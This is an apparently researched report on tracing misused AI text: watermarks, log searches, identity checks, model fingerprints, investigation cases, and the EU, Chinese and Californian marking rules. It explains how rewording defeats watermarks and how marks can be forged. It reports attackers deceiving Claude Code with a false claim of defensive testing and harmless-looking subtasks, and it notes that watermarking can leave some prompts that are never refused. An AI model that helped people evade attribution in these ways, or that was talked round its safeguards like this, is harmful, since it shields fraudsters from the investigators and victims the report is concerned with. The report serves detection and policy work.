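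OpenAI's detector caught only 17% of marked passages after a moderate rewording, so a negative result is of very little use when somebody may have edited the text. The 17% figure applies to one kind of edit, made without the key, at one text length. Li told 樊 that the mark is mainly useful against people who copy and paste a model's output unchanged. Much misuse may take that form, since a fraudster who sends thousands of messages has little reason to edit each one.

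Outside researchers have already examined the cost of preserving randomness. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, asked how small a share of a long text can keep the mark before every possible detector fails. Let n be the number of tokens, let n^−p be the share that still carry the mark, and let n^−q be the probability that the model gives to everything except its first choice. For large n, detection is possible if

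p + q < ½ for textGrain, and 2p + q < 1 for Aaronson's method.

The two conditions agree when q is zero, but textGrain does worse when the model's first choice for each word is nearly certain. In a text of 10,000 tokens where the first choice always has a probability of 90%, textGrain would need about 10% of the tokens to keep the mark, ignoring constant factors, while Aaronson's method would need about 3%. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee attribute the difference to textGrain's fixed number of columns, because they can construct a method that preserves just as much randomness and remains detectable where textGrain is not.

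OpenAI reported that textGrain "matched or exceeded" the other methods it tried, including SynthID-Text, but published no figures for the comparison. This report and the theorem could both be right, because the theorem concerns very long and heavily edited texts. Aaronson's method also needs a more elaborate detector to gain its advantage, since its limit with the simple sum of scores is the same as textGrain's.

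### Texts that leave little choice

All of these methods influence choices where more than one word is plausible. In Anthropic's example, a sentence names Isaac Newton's most famous work, and the word after *Principia* has to be "Mathematica", so a watermark cannot influence it. In Aaronson's method, a token with a probability of 99% is almost always chosen, whatever its number, and its average score is 1.01, barely above the 1.00 of unmarked text. A detector would need tens of thousands of such tokens to distinguish marked text from unmarked text.

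*Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* describes a detector that works if the text contains a stretch whose choices had enough total entropy, which normally grows in proportion to length. A short message therefore carries little signal even if its wording was fairly free, and a long one may too if the model had few real choices. Srinivasan (2024), in *Detecting AI fingerprints*, writes that a children's story is easy to watermark, computer code and mathematics homework are harder, and a copy of the Declaration of Independence is impossible.

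Code is hard to watermark because the next token is often close to certain. *HeavyWater and SimplexWater* (Tsur, Long and colleagues, 2025) explains this problem and looks for designs that get more signal out of such text. Anthropic notes that the mark can still appear where a choice is arbitrary, such as in comments. Bisztray and colleagues' code classifier also relied most on comments. Comments are easy to delete, so watermarks and classifiers share a weakness when the harm comes from malicious code.

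The watermark is similarly weak in the fraud example if the model only adapts an old script, because it copies nearly every word and has almost no word choices left to carry the mark. The mark is at full strength when the fraudster has the model translate the script, since the model then chooses every word. The people behind the law-firm scam often used ChatGPT for translation, so some real fraud would leave a usable mark.

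### What a positive result establishes

If the scam messages carry Claude's mark, the police learn that Claude probably produced or processed them and that Anthropic is the company to approach first. The mark contains no information about the user, the organisation or the conversation, so the police have to find the deployment and the account from other records.

A watermark does not establish authorship either. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) notes that a press release written by a press officer could carry the watermark if Claude cleaned it up or translated it. Anthropic expects light proofreading to leave too few of Claude's words for the watermark to be detected. Detection therefore depends on how many words the model chose, which can have little to do with whose ideas they express. For example, a tenant's own complaint to a landlord would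 test positive after a model translated it, while a fraudster's script might test negative if a model had only corrected it.

The strength of a positive result as evidence depends on the detection threshold. At the rates OpenAI reported for 200-token passages, a positive result is about 80 times as likely for marked text as for other text. Most positive results could still be wrong if marked texts are rare. A stricter threshold would reduce this problem but miss more marked text. In the green-list illustration, cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.01% would lower the detection of unaltered 200-token passages from 98% to about 70%, but a positive result would then be about 7,000 times as likely for marked text as for other text. The stricter threshold would clearly be better for a criminal trial, though police looking for leads might prefer the looser one.

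Watermarks also avoid two weaknesses of classifiers. If the text came from a model that the detector doesn't cover, a watermark detector finds no match instead of attributing the text to the wrong model. A provider can also keep the same key when it releases a new version, so accuracy need not fall as ATLAS's did on newer models.

Each detector recognises only its own provider's mark. Investigators who don't know the source have to try each provider's detector, and each test adds a chance of error. With ten detectors at a 1% false-positive rate, an unmarked text has an almost 10% chance of matching at least one. If no detector finds a mark, the text could come from a person, an unmarked model, or a marked model whose output was later edited.

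### Forged marks and secret keys

A watermark is good evidence against a provider only if others cannot forge it. Srinivasan thought in 2024 that forgery was probably less common than evasion, but that it could become important if people used watermarks to decide who was liable. A fraudster might forge one so that the police spend months investigating the wrong company, and a competitor might do so to embarrass a rival.

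Someone can also mislead investigators without forging a watermark. Suppose Claude writes a harmless 400-token notice about online banking, and a fraudster inserts a sentence telling customers to move their savings to a "safe account". The detector will probably still find the watermark because Claude wrote most of the text, even though the fraudster wrote the only harmful sentence.

Providers guard against forgery by keeping their keys and usually their detectors private. OpenAI and Anthropic give access only to approved organisations. Li told 樊 that unrestricted access would help people who want to remove marks. But when detection is private, a court or a defendant has to trust a result from the company whose model is under suspicion. *DHMark* (2026) points out that private detection concentrates checking in one place, while a public detection rule that also lets people create marked text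 would make the mark worthless as proof of origin.

DHMark aims to let outsiders verify a watermark that only the provider can create. A verified mark is meant to show only that a text contains evidence the provider authorised, not that the whole document is the provider's unaltered output. DHMark also describes an earlier system, PVMark, which uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic technique that shows a calculation is correct without revealing its secret inputs. A provider could use PVMark to show that it had run its detector honestly while keeping its key secret.

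*Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026) proposes using two keys. The provider lets the public test for one mark and keeps the key to the other private. A forger who uses the public detector can learn to imitate only the public mark, so a private test with both keys catches most such forgeries. The researchers tested this only on their own watermarks in open-weight models. The scheme would suit liability disputes well, since the public could do a first check and a court could order the second.

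### Quality and guardrails

Anthropic says its watermark has no practical effect on quality. It cites its own tests and Google DeepMind's experiment with Gemini, which found no statistically significant difference in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings between marked and unmarked answers. OpenAI compared its Astra model's benchmark scores with and without textGrain.

| Benchmark | With watermark | Without watermark |
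|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 94.44% | 93.94% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 (software engineering) | 72.80% | 71.68% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (tasks in a computer terminal) | 53.90% | 56.06% |

GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so the difference there is one answer. The scores show no sign of a general loss of ability, but they measure correct answers and working code, not the quality of prose.

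Critics worry that watermarking makes the prose worse. The technology writer John Gruber, quoted in Keyvan's *AI text watermarking and quality loss* (2026), called it unacceptable for a writing tool to give up any clarity or meaning for hidden clues. 404 Media objected that the people who judged the quality were data scientists or users who ask AI to write for them, not people who care about reading and writing.

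For methods that leave the average unchanged, much of this objection can be answered mathematically, without any judges. The model would have chosen between "overcast" and "grey" at random anyway. To a reader who sees one answer and doesn't have the key, every word is exactly as probable as it would have been without the watermark, so the text is no less clear than it would be with ordinary random sampling. The objection is stronger against the green-list method, which does change the probabilities. It also has some force when people want variety. If a novelist asks for ten versions of an opening sentence, all ten are generated with the same key, and they may resemble one another more than ten unmarked versions would. OpenAI designed the entropy budget to limit this effect.

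A watermark can also change how a model behaves and make it less secure, according to research reported in *AI watermarking could make LLM guardrail adherence unpredictable* (Hale, 2026). Guardrails are safeguards meant to stop a model from giving harmful answers.

A fixed key could have such an effect even if the average over keys stays the same. An unmarked model might refuse a borderline request 95% of the time. Under Aaronson's method, each wording of that request gets the same response on every attempt, so the model either always refuses it or never does. Across many wordings the refusal rate would still be about 95%, but there would be a few that the model never refuses. SynthID-Text and textGrain leave some randomness, so the effect should be weaker with them. A provider that tests refusals with the watermark off could miss those failures, and would do better to test the version the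 public will use.

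## Usage logs, identity checks and model fingerprints

A watermark can lead the police to a provider such as Anthropic or OpenAI, but not to the customer who asked for the text. To find that customer, the provider needs records of what its model wrote and for whom. Providers have to set up logging and fingerprinting before launch, because they cannot log a conversation after it has ended or add a fingerprint to weights that people have already downloaded. The EU's code on marking AI-generated content treats logging as optional, while China regulates how long providers must keep logs.

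### Searching a provider's past outputs

Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, proposed searching a model's past outputs in the way that plagiarism software searches old essays:

1. The provider saves everything its model writes.
2. Software converts each output into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content.
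3. When somebody submits a suspect text, the software converts that too and compares it with every stored vector.
4. If the highest similarity exceeds a threshold, the software reports a match.

The similarity of two vectors a and b is a·b/(|a||b|), which equals 1 for an exact copy. Lowering the threshold catches heavier rewrites, but it also flags more human texts with similar content. Krishna and colleagues also tried BM25, a standard search formula that counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight. It detected rewritten texts better than the neural encoder they compared it with.

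In the main test, a paraphrasing program rewrote 3,000 answers of about 300 tokens from each of three models. These are the detection rates for one of them, GPT-2 XL, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Method | Original answers | Heavily paraphrased answers |
|---|---|---|
| Log search with BM25 | 100% | 98% |
| Green-list watermark | 100% | 56% |
| OpenAI's 2023 classifier | 59% | 33% |
| DetectGPT, a detector that needs no training | 75% | 8% |

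A log search also works where watermarks are weakest, such as on computer code or an old scam script that a model has copied with the bank's name changed. But a match doesn't establish who first wrote the words. If a model recites the Gettysburg Address, the speech enters the log, and other copies of it will then match. Krishna and colleagues suggest also searching the training data to catch such cases.

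Short messages are harder to trace. With only the first 20 words of a paraphrased text, the search found fewer than a quarter of the matches, and accuracy levelled off at around 50 tokens. A reworded 40-token scam message might therefore escape, although an unaltered one would not. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) also reports that five rounds of paraphrasing cut the accuracy of log searches by 75% in one experiment, though the texts may have lost some of their original meaning.

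Paraphrased text is harder to detect in larger logs because they contain more near-matches. When Krishna and colleagues enlarged their database from 1 million to 15 million texts, detection of paraphrases fell from 98.3% to 97.3% for book-like texts and from 90.0% to 80.4% for texts resembling Wikipedia articles. They put ChatGPT's traffic in 2023 at 2 billion visits a month, so at one answer per visit, 15 million texts is about five hours of output. The test does not show how well the search would work on a year of output. Police could reduce the problem by searching only the days before the messages were sent.

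Chatbot output is cheap to store and quick to search. At 500 tokens per visit, ChatGPT's monthly output came to a trillion tokens, or about 5 terabytes, which a laptop could have searched in 130 seconds. A hundred times as much text would take up 500 terabytes, compared with more than 100,000 terabytes for Google's search index.

A log match is easier to check than a classifier's result, because an investigator can compare the suspect text with the logged output directly. The provider can name the customer only if it also stored the account and time with each output. Each search covers only one provider's models, so police who don't know which model produced the text have to ask every company.

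Liability can give a provider a financial reason to keep no logs, but Krishna and colleagues point to a reason to keep them. A company accused of producing a malicious text could use its log to show that the text came from elsewhere. This defence works only if the log is complete, so an outsider would have to confirm that the company hadn't deleted anything.

### Checking who the customer is

A usage log links activity to an account, which may be under a false name. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes identity checks for "a few use cases". Individuals show a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number. An outside company, Persona, holds the images, and Anthropic can view them when it needs to, for instance to review an appeal.

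OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* sets out similar checks for some products and models. Each person can verify only one account or organisation, which makes it harder for a banned customer to return. A school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026 shows the value of such a rule. According to *Your ChatGPT Conversations Are Not Private* (Lee, 2026), OpenAI had banned an account linked to the shooter for violent content eight months before the shooting, but a second account stayed active. A check that applies only to certain features might not have connected the two accounts.

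OpenAI requires extra identification from security researchers who want its most capable hacking tools. Under its *Trusted Access for Cyber* programme, individuals need a hardware security key, a small device that confirms each login, and existing members had until 1 October 2026 to get one. Members without a key keep ordinary access to ChatGPT, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. OpenAI's application form for organisations, *Enterprise Trusted Access for Cyber*, states that the extra identification is "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

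Stolen credentials are one reason an identity check may not reveal who misused a model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes extortionists who stole a company's API keys, the strings of characters that let software use a model. They used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Even a perfect identity check would have led investigators to the company, not the extortionists. An API key usually works for anyone who has copied it, even if a hardware key protects the account holder's login.

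Governments can also require checks on customers who rent computing power. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and keep records. Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes New Requirements for U.S. IaaS Providers* explains that the companies would also have to report foreign customers who train large models with the potential for malicious cyber activity. The rule was still a proposal in March 2025, according to the AGORA database entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024). Governments can also impose such checks through chip export rules. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) reports that US guidelines make customer checks a condition of licences to sell certain chips to China.

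Checks on computing power could detect someone who alters an open-weight model on rented machines, whom no model provider can see. But the fraudster in the example uses a home computer to fine-tune a small model on a few thousand messages, which takes far less computing power than training a large model.

Identity checks create a privacy risk, since a leak would expose passports and faces. ID Tech's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* notes that the US Government Accountability Office has warned about sensitive identity data accumulating with a few vendors. Requiring checks only for dangerous capabilities reduces that risk and lets other users stay anonymous, but it misses most fraud, because writing a plausible fake bank notice doesn't require those capabilities.

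### Identifiers for AI agents

Chocron and colleagues found that the victim of an AI agent usually cannot tell which account is behind it. An agent identifier would link the agent to the account. The company hosting the model would issue a code for each session and sign it cryptographically so that nobody else could forge one. The agent would present the code whenever it opened a website or sent a message. A victim could report the code to the host, which would look up the account. If the code changed with every session, websites couldn't use it to track a customer across the internet.

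Identifiers suit services that can refuse visitors. A bank could refuse any agent without a valid identifier, but someone receiving a text message can't practically do that. An agent running privately on an open-weight model could also pose as a human visitor. The identifier must also be outside the agent's control. When Hugging Face was attacked, it could have used an identifier to learn whom to call only if OpenAI's systems had automatically attached one to the agent's traffic.

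### Recognising a copied model

A model fingerprint is a property that lets people recognise a running model as a copy or descendant of another. Developers can plant one by training the model to give odd answers to a few secret questions, which they can later ask a suspect model. If an unrelated model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving each planted answer, and the answers were independent, the chance of it matching all three answers in a three-question test would be one in a billion. A developer that shares its weights with ten partners could plant different answers in each copy and find out whose copy leaked.

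Most planted fingerprints that can be checked through ordinary prompts use secret pairs of this kind, according to *The Shape of Ownership* (2026). The paper's method, PROSE, spreads the evidence over many answers. The developer trains the model to organise its conclusions on one subject according to private patterns, then asks a suspect model ordinary questions on that subject and tests statistically whether the patterns recur. The person running the copy should find these questions harder to recognise and block.

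Other methods look for traits that the model already has. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) describes a method that restricts the suspect model to a fixed set of answers. Answers to natural questions are poor evidence because unrelated models share public knowledge and may all answer correctly. The method therefore looks for preferences specific to the original model, and takes into account that fine-tuning may have weakened them in a descendant. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists other traits, including word frequencies and a tendency to flatter users. It also describes ErrorTrace, which relies on recurring mistakes because unrelated models are less likely to share these than correct answers.

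All of these tests require querying the running model. The 500 scam messages contain none of the planted answers, because the fraudster never asked the secret questions. Police could use a fingerprint after seizing the computer, or earlier if the fraudster let the model chat with victims, since an officer could pose as a victim. Even then, they would learn only which model the fraudster had started from, which narrows the search very little if it is a popular open-weight model.

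Cebrian and colleagues list fingerprinting among the new methods needed for attribution. It would help a regulator show that a company is selling access to a disguised copy of somebody else's model. It would help much less with their main concern, an anonymous text that nobody has traced to a model.

### How investigators found the users

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. They persuaded Claude that they worked for security firms running defensive tests, and divided the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate. Their sustained activity eventually exposed them. At its peak, it involved thousands of requests, several per second, which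 is faster than any person could type. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts.

Account and request records made it possible to trace the misuse, so nobody had to work out which model had written a piece of code. Analyzing the code might not have helped, because the attackers relied mainly on ordinary open-source hacking tools. The records are less informative about who held the accounts. Anthropic named a Chinese state-sponsored group, with "high confidence" according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), but Anthropic's report gives no evidence for the attribution.

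The first known US federal warrant for ChatGPT data came from a case in which investigators had been trying since 2019 to identify someone suspected of running or moderating at least 15 dark-web forums, according to heise online's *Precedent*. The suspect then gave an undercover agent the wording of some ChatGPT prompts and replies. As Pfefferkorn explains, investigators used the warrant to ask OpenAI for whichever account had entered one specific prompt and received two long, distinctive replies, so a false match was very unlikely. OpenAI responded with a spreadsheet, but its contents are not public, so it is hard to know how much the search contributed to the arrest.

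Chatbot records can also be useful when police already have a suspect. Information Age's *Sydney man allegedly used ChatGPT in court data breach* (2026) reports on a man accused of downloading almost 9,000 restricted court documents. Police seized two laptops and charged him in April 2025. Prosecutors allege that ChatGPT wrote his downloading software, and they want to use his conversations with it as evidence. He has pleaded not guilty. His lawyer indicated that the defence might not dispute who was responsible for some of the conduct, but argued that prosecutors must prove he knew he lacked authorisation. The conversations may therefore matter most as evidence of what he knew. *ChatGPT como testigo* (Racovsky, 2026) cites a *Washington Post* count of at least 12 American cases in two years involving chatbot records, and experts who consider such records unusually revealing about intent.

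| Case | Where investigators started | Evidence that made the link | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Unusual activity on Claude | Anthropic's account and request records | Who controlled the accounts |
| Dark-web forums, 2025 | Prompts and replies quoted by the suspect | A search of OpenAI's records for that wording | How much the search helped |
| Sydney court documents, 2025–26 | A known suspect | ChatGPT conversations, offered as evidence of knowledge | Whether the suspect knew that the access was unauthorised |
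| Biden robocall, 2024 | Recorded calls to voters | Telephone records | Whether ElevenLabs could confirm the source of the audio |

If the models in these cases had run on the users' own machines, no company could have looked up the prompts quoted to the undercover agent, so investigators could not have traced them that way. The organisations under attack might still have found the intruders in their own network records, but no provider would have noticed the campaign and warned them. Attackers can already download much of the software needed to run such a campaign, including PentAGI, a public framework that Anthropic mentions. The Sydney case would have changed least, because police had the laptops and could have looked for the conversations there.

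Published cases are a poor guide to how often tracing works. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases for its September 2026 report, and writes that they "aren't typical misuse". Its larger study of 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse covers only people it caught. Suppose 1,000 careless and 1,000 careful people misuse a model, and the provider catches half of the careless and 5% of the careful. Careless users would make up 91% of the known cases but only half of all cases. People who run models privately would not appear in the provider's figures.

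### Privacy and free expression

Searching user data to find a fraudster can also expose people who have done nothing wrong. Pfefferkorn warns that any company storing readable user data will eventually receive government requests for it, and that their number will grow. OpenAI received 71 such requests in the second half of 2024, twice as many as in the previous six months. In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (2026), Pfefferkorn recounts that "geofence" warrants, which ask for data on everybody who was in a certain area, grew to make up more than a quarter of all the US warrants Google received. Google then changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer answer them.

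The equivalent for LLMs is a "reverse prompt warrant", which police would use to identify everybody who entered a certain prompt. A search for the exact text of a scam message would probably find one account, but a search for everybody who asked for a message from a bank's security department would also find bank employees, people teaching fraud prevention and perhaps novelists. Pfefferkorn is especially concerned about prompts on protest, abortion or immigration status. People may avoid asking about these subjects if they think the police could read their questions.

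One reply is that a court has to approve the search. Pfefferkorn argues that police need a warrant for prompts and replies because the US Stored Communications Act protects them as the contents of communications. OpenAI's policy requires a warrant, while xAI's also mentions subpoenas. OpenAI also requires a request to identify the account "unambiguously", which should rule out the broadest searches if the company follows its policy. But a warrant requirement does not prevent disclosure in civil cases. Lee reports that a US federal judge ruled, in lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, that OpenAI could not keep the shooter's conversations sealed.

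Providers can also delete records after a fixed time. In 2023 OpenAI kept deleted chats for 30 days, which may be long enough for a bank fraud that victims notice within a week, but not for an investigation that lasts six years. Under European data protection law, a fraudster could also ask the provider to erase the evidence. Krishna and colleagues think that the law's exceptions, such as the one for legal claims, could justify temporarily refusing such requests. This is a good argument for preserving the records of an account already under suspicion, but a weaker one for keeping everyone's conversations in case some turn out to matter.

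If the search were public, a stranger could also use it to test whether a private fact appeared in somebody's conversations. Krishna and colleagues suggest limiting the service to trusted users, giving only yes-or-no answers and capping the number of queries.

A provider could also delete the text and keep only hashes of it. It could hash every run of eight consecutive words with a secret key and store the results with an account number. A 40-word message contains 33 such runs. If somebody later submits the message, the provider hashes it the same way and looks for matches. Changing a tenth of the words at random would leave about 14 runs intact, which is still strong evidence unless the runs are stock phrases. Changing a quarter would leave about three, and a full paraphrase might leave none, so this method loses most of the resistance to rewriting that Krishna and colleagues measured.

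If the provider stored only hashes of the text, nobody could browse the conversations, and a warrant for every prompt about abortion would return nothing, because hashes don't reveal what a text is about. A court could still order the provider to find out who had generated a particular leaflet. Pfefferkorn asks what technical changes would leave OpenAI unable to answer reverse prompt warrants, as Google made itself unable to answer similar warrants for location history. The most complete protection would be to keep no searchable record, which a law requiring searchable logs would prohibit.

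## Laws that require outputs to be marked and detectable

A watermark or log helps an outsider only if the provider has set it up and lets someone check texts against it. The EU, China and California now have laws that require this in different forms. The EU's law covers text and took effect in August 2026. It resembles a 2023 proposal by researchers to make a working detector a condition of releasing a model.

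### A detector as a condition of release

Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2023), in *State-of-the-art Foundation AI Models Should be Accompanied by Detection Mechanisms*, proposed a rule that before releasing a new state-of-the-art model, a developer would have to demonstrate a mechanism that reliably distinguishes the model's output from other content. On release, the developer would have to offer this mechanism free to the public, so that anyone could check whether the model had produced all or part of a text or image.

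The main aim is to let people know whether a person or a machine produced what they are reading. A teacher needs to know this to judge what a pupil has learned, and a social media company needs it to find large disinformation campaigns. Knott and colleagues mention police work against phishing among several uses, and stress that using AI to write is not wrong in itself. Their detector would not identify the user. It would help with misuse mainly by matching text to one developer's model, so that the police know which company to approach.

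The group wanted to regulate the few developers of underlying models rather than the many businesses that build on them. A shop's customer-service bot would not need its own detector, because the underlying model's detector would cover it. The rule would exempt models that a client company uses only internally.

It would also let the developer choose between watermarks, a classifier and a search of its logs, and switch when a better method appeared. The group thought log searches deserved more attention, partly because Krishna and colleagues had found them hard to defeat by paraphrasing.

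The tool would work like plagiarism software. For a short text it would give a probability with a margin of error, and for a very short one it could return no result. For a long text it would highlight the passages that probably came from the model. A text with a few scattered AI suggestions would count as human-written. Since each detector covers only one developer's models, people would also need a shared tool that sends a text to all the common detectors and combines their results. The group suggested that a company, a non-profit organisation, a regulator or the developers themselves could run it.

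The proposal depends heavily on the word "reliable", but Knott and colleagues did not define it or give an error rate. A developer would have to show that its detector was "effective in the current adversarial context", meaning against the evasion methods in use at the time. OpenAI's text detector would struggle to meet that standard in 2026, since moderate rewording usually defeats it. Regulators who applied the standard strictly might have to block every LLM, but if they accepted the performance of the best available detector, a developer could comply with a tool that fails against anyone who edits the text.

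Downloadable models are another difficulty, because users can remove the code that supports detection. The group replied that most such models are modified versions of a few well-known ones. If those few supported detection and their licences required users to keep it, many of the modified versions would support it too. Regulators could also easily find popular models. For small groups that ignore the rule, the researchers proposed relying on ordinary police work, as police already do with people who commit fraud from home computers.

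Knott and colleagues also left open whether the rule should apply to small companies and university laboratories, and how it should treat text that a person has edited. In the one precedent they could point to, OpenAI worked with outside partners to test how well classifiers recognised output from its model GPT-2 before releasing the full version in 2019. Accuracy was about 95% on texts of around 200 words, but as low as 74% when the model had been customised for a particular subject. OpenAI did not say that it would have withheld GPT-2 if detection had failed, and it did not document a similar process for GPT-3 or GPT-4.

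### Article 50(2) and its code of practice

Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) wrote in *AI content detection in the emerging information ecosystem* that their proposal had helped shape the EU's AI Act. Article 50(2) of the Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to ensure that outputs are "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Their methods must be effective, robust, reliable and compatible with other tools, as far as is technically feasible given the cost and the state of the art. The duty does not cover systems that assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the user's input.

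The feasibility clause lets a provider release a model even if nobody can yet mark its text well, which a strict standard would prevent. The drawback is that the article guarantees no minimum rate of detection.

The Act also differs from the 2023 proposal in which companies must mark outputs. It covers the provider of an AI system, such as a chatbot, as well as the developer of the model inside it. A small firm that builds a chatbot on somebody else's model must therefore mark what the chatbot writes.

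The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), published in June 2026, sets out the details. Its drafters were independent experts, including Dino Pedreschi, who had co-led the project behind the 2023 proposal. The code is voluntary and adds no duties to those in the Act, according to the European Commission's questions and answers of the same title. Signing it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act.

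By 18 November, 103 organisations had signed the part for providers, according to the European Commission (2026). They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are not on the list. The Act still applies to them if they offer such systems in the EU, but they must show compliance another way.

Signatories to the code normally mark images, audio, video and text inside files such as PDFs with both a watermark and digitally signed metadata, which is information stored with a file. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so a watermark is enough. The code requires one for plain text longer than 200 tokens and exempts "very short text", which Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) takes to mean anything shorter.

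The 40-token scam messages fall well under the threshold. If the fraudster asked for ten at once, the answer would run to about 400 tokens and would need a mark, but each message, once separated, would carry only a small part of the evidence. A provider may find it simpler to mark everything, because the software chooses each token before it knows how long the answer will be.

Providers may keep a searchable log of outputs, but under the code this does not replace marking. Freshfields notes that the first draft required logging or fingerprinting "where necessary". Fingerprinting here means storing a condensed description of each output, not planting a signature in the model. Under the final version, a log must contain only outputs, users must have control over what it records and for how long, and the provider must delete entries that have served their purpose. Bontcheva and colleagues add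 that these rules do not create a general commitment to retain prompts.

This clearly departs from the 2023 proposal, under which a log search alone could have met the requirement. It also means signatories don't have to use the method that worked best against paraphrasing in Krishna and colleagues' test. The restrictions protect honest users from the kind of search that worries Pfefferkorn, but if users can decide what a log records, fraudsters can too.

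Signatories must offer a free detector, although a provider with fewer than a million monthly users may charge very heavy users. The detector is always free for regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers. In principle, the public has access to the detector whenever it might encounter the content. For plain text, a provider may limit access to verified experts until the technology becomes more reliable.

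Some of the smaller requirements would help a court. A user can download a detection result with a digital signature, the time of the test and a hash of the text, which make the result hard to alter or attach to another text. When a provider replaces its detector, the new one must still detect old marks. If the provider goes out of business, it must give the detector to the authorities. This evidence could therefore outlast the 30 days for which OpenAI kept deleted chats in 2023.

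The code also requires signatories to make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027. They can adopt a standard way to query one another's detectors, run a joint detector, put a publicly readable "signpost" in the content that names the right detector, or use an equally good alternative.

False matches add up when a text goes through every provider's detector. With 103 independent detectors, each with a 1% false-positive rate, a text written by a person would have a 64% chance of matching at least one. A signpost would avoid this by sending the text to a single detector. However, a signpost in plain text has to be readable by anyone, so it could be easier to copy or remove than a secret watermark.

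The code requires providers to measure errors on texts of different lengths and subjects, and to test their marks against paraphrasing, translation and deliberate attacks. It sets no maximum error rate. Providers use their own benchmarks until recognised ones exist.

### Is marking really a condition of release?

Article 50(2) began to apply on 2 August 2026. Under a package of EU amendments called the Digital Omnibus, systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. A provider that breaches the article can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

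Marking is a duty before release in the sense that a provider that launches an unmarked system today breaks the law from the first day. Bontcheva and colleagues also have signatories test their marks and detectors before launch. But the provider needs no approval, and no outsider has to see the results before launch. A regulator can ask for the documents and for access to the detector, probably when the system already has many users. Knott and colleagues' 2023 proposal put the demonstration before release but did not name an authority to judge it.

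The weaker version may still be easy to enforce against a known provider. An official could use the chatbot like any other customer, collect 1,000 long answers and run them through the provider's detector. If the detector finds 95% of unedited answers in the provider's own tests but only 10% of the official's, the official has grounds to ask the provider for an explanation.

### Two companies, two approaches

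Anthropic and OpenAI both signed the code, but they mark very different shares of their output.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Text in the company's own products | Marked worldwide, for supported models | Marked in the EU, for eligible ChatGPT and Codex users |
| Text that customers obtain through the API | Marked, for supported models | Marked only if the customer switches it on, for selected models |
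| Who can use the text detector | Regulators, police, media, researchers and similar bodies, and businesses checking their own Claude output | Approved researchers and expert organisations, case by case |

Anthropic marks text from every model launched since 2 August and has been extending this to earlier models. It planned to finish the last of this work, on Amazon's cloud service, by 10 November.

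On 5 October, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT and Codex, its programming agent, would get the watermark in the EU over the following weeks. Both were on the market before August, so the transition period gave the company until 2 December to comply. According to Rijo, OpenAI did not say what makes a user's text eligible for the watermark. It declined to make marking a global default because it wanted room to learn from real use. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations".

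An API customer who offers a chatbot in the EU is usually the provider of that system, so the customer, as well as OpenAI, has to make sure that the chatbot's text is marked. This gives an honest business a reason to turn the watermark on, but a fraudster can open an API account and leave it off, with no need to edit messages to remove it.

OpenAI's policy may also give fewer groups access to its detector than the code requires. The code (Bontcheva et al.) requires access for police, media, fact-checkers and civil society groups with a legitimate need, as well as for researchers. Whether the first phase complies depends on which "expert organisations" OpenAI approves.

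In 2024 Knott and colleagues expected a "Brussels effect", in which companies adopt an EU rule everywhere because running two versions of a product is inconvenient. Anthropic has done this, but OpenAI has not. Competition may explain the difference. Knott and colleagues cite a *Wall Street Journal* report about an OpenAI survey, in which nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it had reliable detection and a rival did not. A company therefore risks losing business if it marks its text and its competitors don't. A law that binds them all reduces that risk, which is a good argument for a mandate, but the risk remains outside the EU.

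### China's labels and California's transparency act

China had rules on marking before the EU did. Knott and colleagues describe a 2022 law that required providers of "deep synthesis" services to attach symbols to what they generate. The Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since 1 September 2025, are more specific and cover text as well as images, audio and video. They require a label that readers can see, such as a notice at the beginning or end of a text, and another in the file's metadata that includes the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. The measures encourage watermarks but do not require them.

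A reference number in a file's metadata could link the file to a particular entry in the provider's records, which the EU's marks are not designed to do. This works only while the metadata survives. If somebody copies the file's text into a text message, both the number and the provider's name are lost.

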